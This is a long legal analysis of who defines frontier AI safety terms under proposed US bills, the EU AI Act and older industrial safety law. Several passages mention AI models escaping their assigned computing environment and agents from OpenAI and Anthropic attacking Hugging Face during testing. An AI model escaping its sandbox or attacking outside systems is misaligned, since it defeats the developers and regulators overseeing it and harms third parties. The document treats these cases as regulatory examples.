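The most detailed text is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill copies much of California's vocabulary, including "foreseeable and material risk", and creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides the work of defining terms among several bodies:

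- Congress defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in the bill itself.
- The Under Secretary must write three sets of rules within 180 days. They cover the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of private auditors, and the criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model or a "material modification" of a framework.
- The Under Secretary may raise the compute and revenue thresholds, but not lower them.
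- The private auditors, called independent verification organisations, propose their own benchmarks for judging the largest developers.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), from the bill's main Democratic sponsor, describes the rulemaking power as narrow, but the auditors would have a larger role than it first appears. They would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No court or agency has settled how to compare faster drug discovery with a small chance of a thousand deaths. Each auditor would choose a method, and the Under Secretary would license the auditor after finding the method "adequate". A court would probably defer to that finding because the bill leaves it to the Under Secretary and it depends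 on technical judgment.

A developer might object that Congress can't hand such decisions to private bodies. The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), because the private company that helped run a telephone subsidy remained subordinate to the FCC. The Under Secretary's power to license auditors and revoke their licences would support rejecting the objection here too.

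Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill treats federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

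Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under a licensing system, the regulator interprets the law each time it grants or refuses approval. A developer that disagrees must sue while its model remains unreleased, so the regulator's reading has considerable practical force even if no judge defers to it.

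The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would include mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Much of the interpretation could then happen in conversations between evaluators and engineers. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, so they have time to decide which terms the regulator should define.

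Giving an agency the power to define a term does not guarantee a prompt definition. In a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, Congress let a federal agency work out the details of what companies must report. Four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's 180 days would be very fast by comparison, especially for an office that the bill creates in a single line of its definitions, which the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes.

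### "Loss of control" without a power to define it

The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" of a frontier model a critical safety incident. Unlike the state laws, it does not require that anyone be hurt. It does not define "loss of control" or expressly give the Under Secretary the power to define it.

Suppose the bill passes, and the Under Secretary publishes guidance that defines loss of control as any action a model takes outside the computing environment its developer assigned to it. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. A developer whose model escapes in the same way decides not to report the escape, because its staff could have shut the model down at any time. The government sues for a penalty.

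The judge has to find the best meaning of the phrase. The developer could point to the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which describes a model "evading control" of its developer. It would argue that, because the drafters used different words for incidents, a "loss" of control must be something worse, such as being unable to stop the model. The government could answer that Congress left out the injury requirement found in the state laws because it wanted to hear about escapes before they did serious harm.

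The Under Secretary's guidance would carry *Skidmore* weight. It helps that the subject is technical and that the guidance came out soon after the law. However, the bill expressly lets the Under Secretary set criteria for a "substantial modification" but not for a "loss of control", and judges often treat such a difference as deliberate. The government might still win, because its reading fits the purpose of an early warning system. But that would depend on the judge agreeing with the reading, and a judge in another part of the country could disagree. "Loss of control" might then mean different things in California and Texas until the Supreme Court settled it.

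The Under Secretary could obtain much of the same information without defining "loss of control." The bill requires rules on the minimum contents of frameworks, and a framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary could use those rules to require every framework to treat an escape from a sandbox as a warning sign that staff must investigate and document. Developers would have to do so because the bill requires them to comply with their frameworks.

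### The same phrase with a power to define it

Now suppose Congress adds a few words, so that the bill covers loss of control "as defined by regulations which the Under Secretary shall prescribe". The Under Secretary proposes the same test, takes public comments and adopts it as a rule.

A developer that sues to overturn the rule has to show that the rule goes beyond anything "loss of control" could mean, or that the Under Secretary ignored important evidence or failed to explain the choice. Offering a better definition is no longer enough. The phrase easily covers an escape from an assigned environment, but it couldn't cover every wrong answer. If models later became able to act in unforeseen ways, the Under Secretary could change the rule by following the same procedure and explaining why.

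Developers would soon argue about the rule's own wording, such as whether the whole internet is part of a model's "assigned environment" if the model has permission to browse the web. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept deference to an agency's reading of its own rules but limited it. The rule must still be ambiguous after the judge has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation, and the agency's reading must be reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment rather than a convenient argument for a lawsuit. A published answer on web browsing, written before any dispute, could meet these conditions.

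*Loper Bright* left *Kisor* in place, but Craig found that lower courts had already begun to disagree about how to apply *Kisor* deference.

### Can a developer wait until the government sues?

A developer might prefer to wait and challenge a rule only if the government seeks a penalty. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) makes waiting easier. A chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted advertising faxes. The FCC had declared that the junk-fax law did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts thought they had to follow the FCC because nobody had challenged its order within the time limit. The Supreme Court held that, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, a district court in an enforcement case must decide for itself what the statute means, giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

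If the Under Secretary had issued only guidance on "loss of control", a developer could ignore it, wait to be sued and ask the judge for a different reading. If the Under Secretary had the power to define the phrase, the developer could still argue that the rule exceeded that power, but not that another definition would be better. Congress could also bar this defense by requiring companies to challenge a rule promptly, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

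Companies can now challenge some agency rules long after they are issued. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit starts when the rule first injures the company that sues. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027, unless Congress set a different limit.

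### Could the regulator impose fines itself?

A jury may decide the facts of an incident, which matter as much as the definition. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury in federal court, because the claim resembled common-law fraud and the penalty was meant to punish him.

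The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which let a federal agency impose fines without a jury for violations of new workplace safety rules. A fine for misleading the public about a model's risks would look much like the one in *Jarkesy*, while a fine for failing to publish a framework or report an escape would look more like those in *Atlas Roofing*, since the common law had no such duties. But the Court in *Jarkesy* read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly, so a cautious AI regulator would seek any large penalty in court.

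The regulator would receive less deference if it went to court because, as in New York, the judge would not be reviewing a decision the agency had already made. The regulator's experts could testify that a model escaped and that the developer could not have stopped it, but jurors might believe the developer's experts instead.

### When a regulator claims too much power

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the EPA from relying on a little-used provision to shift electricity generation away from coal.

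The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. Using that power to demand better testing would survive a major questions challenge. If the Under Secretary used it to require every developer to stop training models above a certain size, developers would invoke the doctrine and would probably win, because a few general words about a document's contents do not clearly authorize halting the largest investments of the country's biggest companies.

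Congress can avoid the problem by being explicit. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A company could still dispute what "imminent" means, and a judge would decide that independently. The judge would be much more cautious about overruling the government on whether a particular model posed such a risk, because that is a scientific prediction.

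### Export controls, where courts have little part

The federal government has already taken AI models off the market without relying on any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, describes the wider arrangement as licensing in all but name.

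*Loper Bright* would have been of little use to Anthropic. The case rests on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and most of what officials do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is exempt from that section and from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments. Congress has long treated export controls as part of foreign and military policy, where it wants officials to act quickly and often in secret.

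The exemption matters because it is unclear what counts as an export. Customers of a hosted model send it questions and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not itself subject to export rules. In January 2025 it issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A developer could ordinarily ask a judge whether giving foreigners access to a model is an export under the best reading of the statute, but under export-control law it usually can't.

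Courts can still hear constitutional claims, for example that an order restricted speech or deprived a company of property without a fair procedure. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar exemption in an older export law, partly because courts could also hear claims that officials had exceeded their powers. But the Supreme Court has since made claims of that second kind very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it said that the agency must have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition, and it compared bringing such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". A company would therefore not win by showing that the agency had adopted a plausible but mistaken reading of "export".

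A company could also disobey and defend itself in court. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove that the law covered what the company did, and judges don't defer to prosecutors on what counts as a crime. Few companies would test the law this way, because a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

A lawsuit over a 19-day withdrawal would barely have started before the models came back, and a judge might then have dismissed it because no order was left to lift. The government may not need an order at all. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the developers comply, they and the White House will settle between themselves what counts as "external", so a judge will have no decision to review.

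## Who settles the meaning of the EU's rules for the largest models?

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the AI Act means, but it does not appear to have ruled yet on the Act's duties for the largest models. For now, developers rely on the European Commission's interpretation and on a code of practice that many of them have signed, neither of which is binding law.

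### Which texts bind a developer?

The Act itself binds every provider it covers. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can change its essential parts. The Act's 24 language versions are equally authentic, so a judge can't rely on the English one alone to decide what "adequate" cybersecurity means. The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, help judges interpret the Act but impose no duties.

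The European Commission can adopt two kinds of binding act under the AI Act. A delegated act changes or adds to details of the law. The Commission could use one to raise the compute threshold or add benchmarks for identifying the most capable models, although Parliament or the Council could block the act. An implementing act sets out how to apply the law. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted this year, governs how officials evaluate models and run cases that may end in a fine. It took effect on 10 August and covers a provider's written reply to preliminary findings and its access to the file, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

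The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission also says it "will base its enforcement action" on the interpretation they set out, so a developer that ignores them should expect a dispute.

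Guidelines restrict the Commission more than they restrict developers. In *Dansk Rørindustri v. Commission* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its published guidelines on fines in a particular case without a reason compatible with equal treatment. A developer that followed the AI guidelines would therefore have a good defence against a fine, even if a court later read the Act more strictly. But developers can't ask a court to annul guidelines they dislike, because the guidelines aren't binding. They have to wait for a decision that relies on the guidelines and challenge that.

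The Code of Practice is the least binding of these texts. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter call the code a "voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright.

### What does signing the Code secure?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported that July, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

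The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the Commission focuses on checking whether a signatory follows the code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments the company has carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter.

The guidelines suggest that companies that don't sign the code compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that these companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. So even Meta will probably have to compare its measures with the code's.

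Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act. If a company meets an official European technical standard, the Act presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers, but following the code creates no such presumption. The Court of Justice could decide that Article 55 requires more than the code does, and a signatory that had followed the code would then have to do more. A signatory that breaks the code hasn't necessarily broken the Act, but it loses its easiest way of proving that it complies.

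The Commission can also approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union". It is debatable whether that would oblige Meta to follow the code or only allow every provider to rely on it.

### How do developers count training compute?

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the "cumulative" computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but the article doesn't list what to include. A recital mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In its guidelines, the Commission says developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

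Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ operations on training a model. It spends another 2 × 10²⁴ on having an older model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 11 × 10²⁴, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even though the training alone was not. The result depends on what the extra 2 × 10²⁴ operations were for:

| Use of the extra 2 × 10²⁴ operations | Total under the guidelines | Over 10²⁵? |
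|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, all of it used | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Generating private training data, of which the developer keeps the best tenth | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Generating data that anyone can access | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Testing the finished model for dangerous abilities | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
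| A failed experiment in generating data, whose results the developer discards | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |

The second and last rows are hard to reconcile. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten, but if it throws away the whole batch as a failed experiment, it counts nothing. A developer close to the threshold would have a reason to describe its rejected data as failed experiments, and the guidelines don't explain how to tell the two apart.

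Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, leaves a bigger gap. The developer counts the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train that model. The small model could therefore stay below 10²⁵ floating-point operations and still have much of the ability of a model trained with ten times that amount. The Commission could still designate the small model as having systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users.

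Developers can use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. An honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is therefore acceptable even though the true figure could be as high as 11.7 × 10²⁴. The presumption depends on the true figure, so a developer that later discovers this figure has passed 10²⁵ must notify the Commission.

Developers and the Commission could also disagree about whether computation after release counts towards the threshold. The recital refers to work done "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines, developers should keep monitoring the total throughout a model's life. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it over the next year, the Commission would probably consider it over the threshold. The developer could cite the recital, but the Commission has the better argument, because Article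 51 doesn't limit the count to work before deployment and a recital can't add that limit.

A company that modifies another provider's model usually takes on none of the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

### How can a developer rebut the presumption?

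A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate how many operations a large training run will use before they start it. When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

A developer's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The developer must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a demanding test. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar test. In *Bytedance v. Commission* (2024), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts,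 upheld a decision that TikTok's owner had failed that test.

The developer in the example might pass. The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time, and officials consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The leading companies now train with far more than 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with that many could be well behind theirs. More and more models will be in this position unless the Commission raises the threshold.

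A developer can't get out of the systemic-risk rules by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good filters still has systemic risk, and the filters only help the developer meet its duty to mitigate that risk. The developer must comply with the rules while it waits for an answer. Before refusing, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision and hears its objections. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

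### What do the American thresholds leave open?

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts the EU's presumption with a 2023 American executive order, under which exceeding 10²⁶ operations was both necessary and sufficient for a model to be covered. The state laws follow the order's approach, so a developer above the threshold can't avoid the rules by proving that its model is mediocre, and state officials can't apply them to an excellent model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

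SB 53's list of what to count does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ for generating synthetic data, its total under the EU rules is 1.1 × 10²⁶. In California, the developer could argue that it used only the first amount to "train" the model, so the act doesn't apply. The attorney general could reply that making the training data is part of training, and that the legislature asked for a liberal reading.

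Neither California nor New York has an official method of counting the operations used in training, though New York's AI office could adopt one. A judge in either state might find the Commission's guidelines useful because they address the same question carefully, but they would carry no authority. Both states' laws also count integer operations, while the EU Act counts only floating-point ones, so a developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic might have a lower total under the EU Act.

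### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

Article 55 does not define how much systemic risk is acceptable after mitigation. Under the code's fourth commitment, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to specify their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model.

The developer chooses the criteria, much as it writes its own capability thresholds under California's law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer must define its risk levels in advance and in measurable terms, so that it can't become more tolerant of risk just before a release. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

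The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. Much like a safety case, the report must justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the developer can release the model without waiting for a response. Signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so officials can review a decision long after the release.

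Suppose a developer decides in March that the risk from hacking is acceptable if a model completes fewer than 20% of a set of simulated attacks. Its new model completes 18% in June, and the company releases it. The AI Office thinks the limit should have been 10%. The developer met its own criterion, so the AI Office would have to argue that the criterion was too lax to satisfy the code or Article 55. If the model had completed 25% and the developer had raised the limit a week before the release, the AI Office would have a much easier case.

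The AI Office can ask for more information and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require further safeguards. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said recalls were possible "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

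The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. As with OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, both sides would have negotiated the wording. This would be the simplest way to define "acceptable" for one company, though other developers might learn little from it.

### How closely would EU judges review the Commission?

A developer has about two months to challenge a binding decision in the General Court. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. A national court can also ask the Court of Justice what the Act means, for example during a contract dispute between a developer and a company that builds products on its model. The Court could therefore define a term in the Act before the Commission has fined anyone.

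EU judges decide for themselves what legislation means, as American federal judges now do. They review complex technical assessments much more lightly, checking that the Commission followed the right procedure, gave reasons, got its facts right and made no "manifest" error. If the Commission rejected the developer's 20% limit, the court would interpret "mitigate" independently but would hesitate to replace the Commission's view of the hacking tests with its own.

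Even under light review, judges can reject the Commission's predictions. The Commission once blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which made drinks cartons, and a maker of plastic bottling machines because of how it expected the combined company to behave. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice agreed with a lower court that the evidence didn't support the prediction. It required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it supports the conclusion. A Commission forecast that a model will help terrorists would have to meet the same test.

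Procedure matters more where judges defer on substance. *Technische Universität München* (1991) concerned the Commission's refusal, on the advice of an expert group, to let a university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Court found the decision invalid, partly because nothing showed that the experts knew the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope. A developer could challenge an AI evaluation in the same way if the evaluators had little experience in a relevant field such as virology.

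Judges have the most freedom over fines. They can set a new amount based on their own view of the case, without finding that the Commission made a manifest error. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, according to its summary of Article 101.

A developer might argue that it wasn't negligent because it followed a sensible reading of an unclear rule. Freight companies made a similar argument in *Schenker* (2013), after a law firm had advised them that their price agreement was legal. The Court held that such a mistake doesn't protect a company from a fine. But the freight companies must have known that they were restricting competition, and a developer that misjudged what counts as training compute might have a better excuse.

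### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The nearest precedents come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like the compute threshold, this is a single number that determines which companies face the strictest rules, and companies have disputed how to count users.

The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. The DSA's rules cover only the second activity, because they concern information from third parties. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated, mainly from the other sellers' share of its sales, that only about 30 million of them counted as users under those rules. In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission, finding that it could count all the visitors because Zalando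 couldn't tell which of them had seen other sellers' products. The court also rejected Zalando's complaint that the rules were too uncertain. Zalando announced that it would appeal.

Record-keeping becomes very important if *Zalando* is applied to AI. Suppose the developer that spent 9 × 10²⁴ operations on training also ran older models for 4 × 10²⁴ operations, partly to generate training data and partly to run safety tests. If its records show that only 0.5 × 10²⁴ of those operations went into generating data, its total is 9.5 × 10²⁴ and no presumption arises. If it has no such records, the Commission could cite *Zalando* and count all 4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵. The developer could still rebut the presumption with evidence about the model's abilities, an option Zalando did not have.

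A week later, Meta and TikTok won a case about how the Commission counts users when it sets the yearly fee that very large platforms pay it for supervising them. The fee depends partly on user numbers, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the individual decisions that charged the companies. The General Court annulled those decisions because the method was an essential part of calculating the fee, and the DSA required the Commission to adopt it in a delegated act. But the judges kept the decisions in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

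Developers could make a similar argument about the compute guidelines. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to calculate training compute, among other things. Instead, the Commission put its counting rules in an annex to non-binding guidelines, which neither Parliament nor the Council had a chance to veto. If the Commission classified a model as having systemic risk only because the guidelines include discarded data, the developer could ask the court to annul the decision on that ground.

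The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 53(5) is about the documents developers must keep, not about which models have systemic risk. The guidelines also let developers choose their own estimation method, and in *Zalando* the court let the Commission apply a threshold without a delegated act on how to count. The developer's argument would be stronger if officials treated the guidelines as fixed rules and refused to consider whether the Act itself supported them. Even if the developer won, the victory might not last, because the Commission could adopt the same counting rules in a delegated act.

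### What has the AI Office enforced since August 2026?

The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone or opened formal proceedings against a developer of a general-purpose model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 providers received them (TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026)). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

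OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the attacks by their agents in the summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

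Any case would probably begin with an argument about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Soares' *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) both describe doubts about how far the Commission's powers reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests.

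The Commission can answer that, under its own guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and developers must assess systemic risk from then on. Developers can reply that guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act. The Commission's position is much stronger if the model was already on the European market when the developer tested it, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could also argue that the escape of an unreleased model shows a wider failure in how its developer assesses risk, including for the models it sells.

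A second dispute could be over incident reporting. The guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" as serious incidents, and include cyberattacks among them. This wording seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face more clearly than California's definition does, and it doesn't require deception or an injury. But the phrase might refer only to attacks on a model and the computers that run it, not to attacks by the model on others.

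The dates may also help OpenAI. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. Under the guidelines, the Commission may fine developers that were "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. It would therefore have a safer case for fining OpenAI over the July attack if it proved that the weaknesses behind the attack continued into August.

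## How have courts read "safe enough" in other industries?

No court has yet decided how much risk an AI developer may accept, but judges have interpreted equally vague wording for coal mines, toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and sewage works. They usually decided whether cost counts and who must prove what. With one costly exception, they left the acceptable amount of risk for others to decide.

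### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure, unless this was not "reasonably practicable". A miner named Edwards died when part of a roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. The board argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much.

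The Court of Appeal ruled for the widow in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Only some roadways needed shoring up, and the board had not compared the cost of doing that with the danger. Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. According to CASCAIDr's summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner must prove this disproportion.

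Suppose a stretch of roof has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of falling and killing one miner. New props would remove the danger for 20 years, which prevents 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the props are worth £4,000.

| Cost of the props | Cost divided by benefit | Ordinary cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 0.75 | Buy | Buy |
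| £6,000 | 1.5 | Don't buy | Buy |
| £20,000 | 5 | Don't buy | Arguable |
| £100,000 | 25 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Asquith gave no figure for "gross", and Britain's Health and Safety Executive has never set a fixed one. Its guidance mentions multipliers from a 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, about 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. With a multiplier of 3, the owner could refuse the £20,000 props.

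Asquith's test is still in use, and it now applies well beyond mines. Parliament used "reasonably practicable" again in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly every British workplace. In 2007 the European Court of Justice rejected a complaint that the phrase gave employers too much latitude.

### Who accepts a safety case?

British regulators also apply Asquith's test before anyone is hurt, when they review safety cases. The nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI. Offshore oil followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that each operator write a safety case for its own installation, because general rules had not made companies think about how their particular platform might fail.

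An operator can't run an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Inspectors read the document, ask questions and can refuse it, so engineers work out much of what "reasonably practicable" means in correspondence with each other. The operator must then follow the procedures it described, much as a Californian developer must follow its frontier AI framework, although the framework doesn't need a regulator's approval first.

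Judges seldom reopen that technical judgment. When reviewing a regulator's decision, a British court asks whether it was lawful and rational, and defers heavily to expert predictions. In *An Taisce v. Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change* (2014), an Irish heritage group argued that Britain should have consulted the Irish public before approving the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. The Court of Appeal disagreed, accepting that the minister could treat a severe accident as very unlikely and rely on the nuclear regulator to deal with the remaining design questions.

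Courts examine safety decisions more closely after somebody has been hurt. A company can face prosecution even if the regulator accepted its safety case, and it then has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable. But judges try to apply the standards of the time. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011), knitting-factory workers had lost some of their hearing from noise at levels that an official code of practice tolerated. The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that an ordinary employer had been entitled to rely on the code in those years. An AI developer in court in 2029 over a release in 2026 would make the same argument, which would be stronger if the developer had relied on an official code rather than a framework it had written alone.

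### One in a billion or one in a thousand

American courts have been more willing to strike rules down. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for airborne benzene, which causes leukaemia at high doses, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless industry can prove otherwise, so it chose the lowest limit it thought companies could meet. It made no finding about how dangerous 10 parts per million was.

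The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the *Benzene* case. The law allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since people don't call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a "significant" risk before it could tighten the limit, although the definition it was working under doesn't contain that word.

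Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person "might well" consider that risk significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could lean towards caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

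An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death per 90,000 years of work, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA might have been able to defend its new limit even with the industry's estimate, but it rejected that estimate and offered none of its own.

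OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical risk assessment, and the limit still stands. The agency has since treated one death per thousand workers over a career as a benchmark for significant risk. That figure came from an example in a part of the opinion that only three of the nine justices joined, and they hadn't offered it as a rule. Anyone who asks a court what "material risk" means in SB 53 should expect people who need a number to use whatever number the judge mentions, even if it is only an example.

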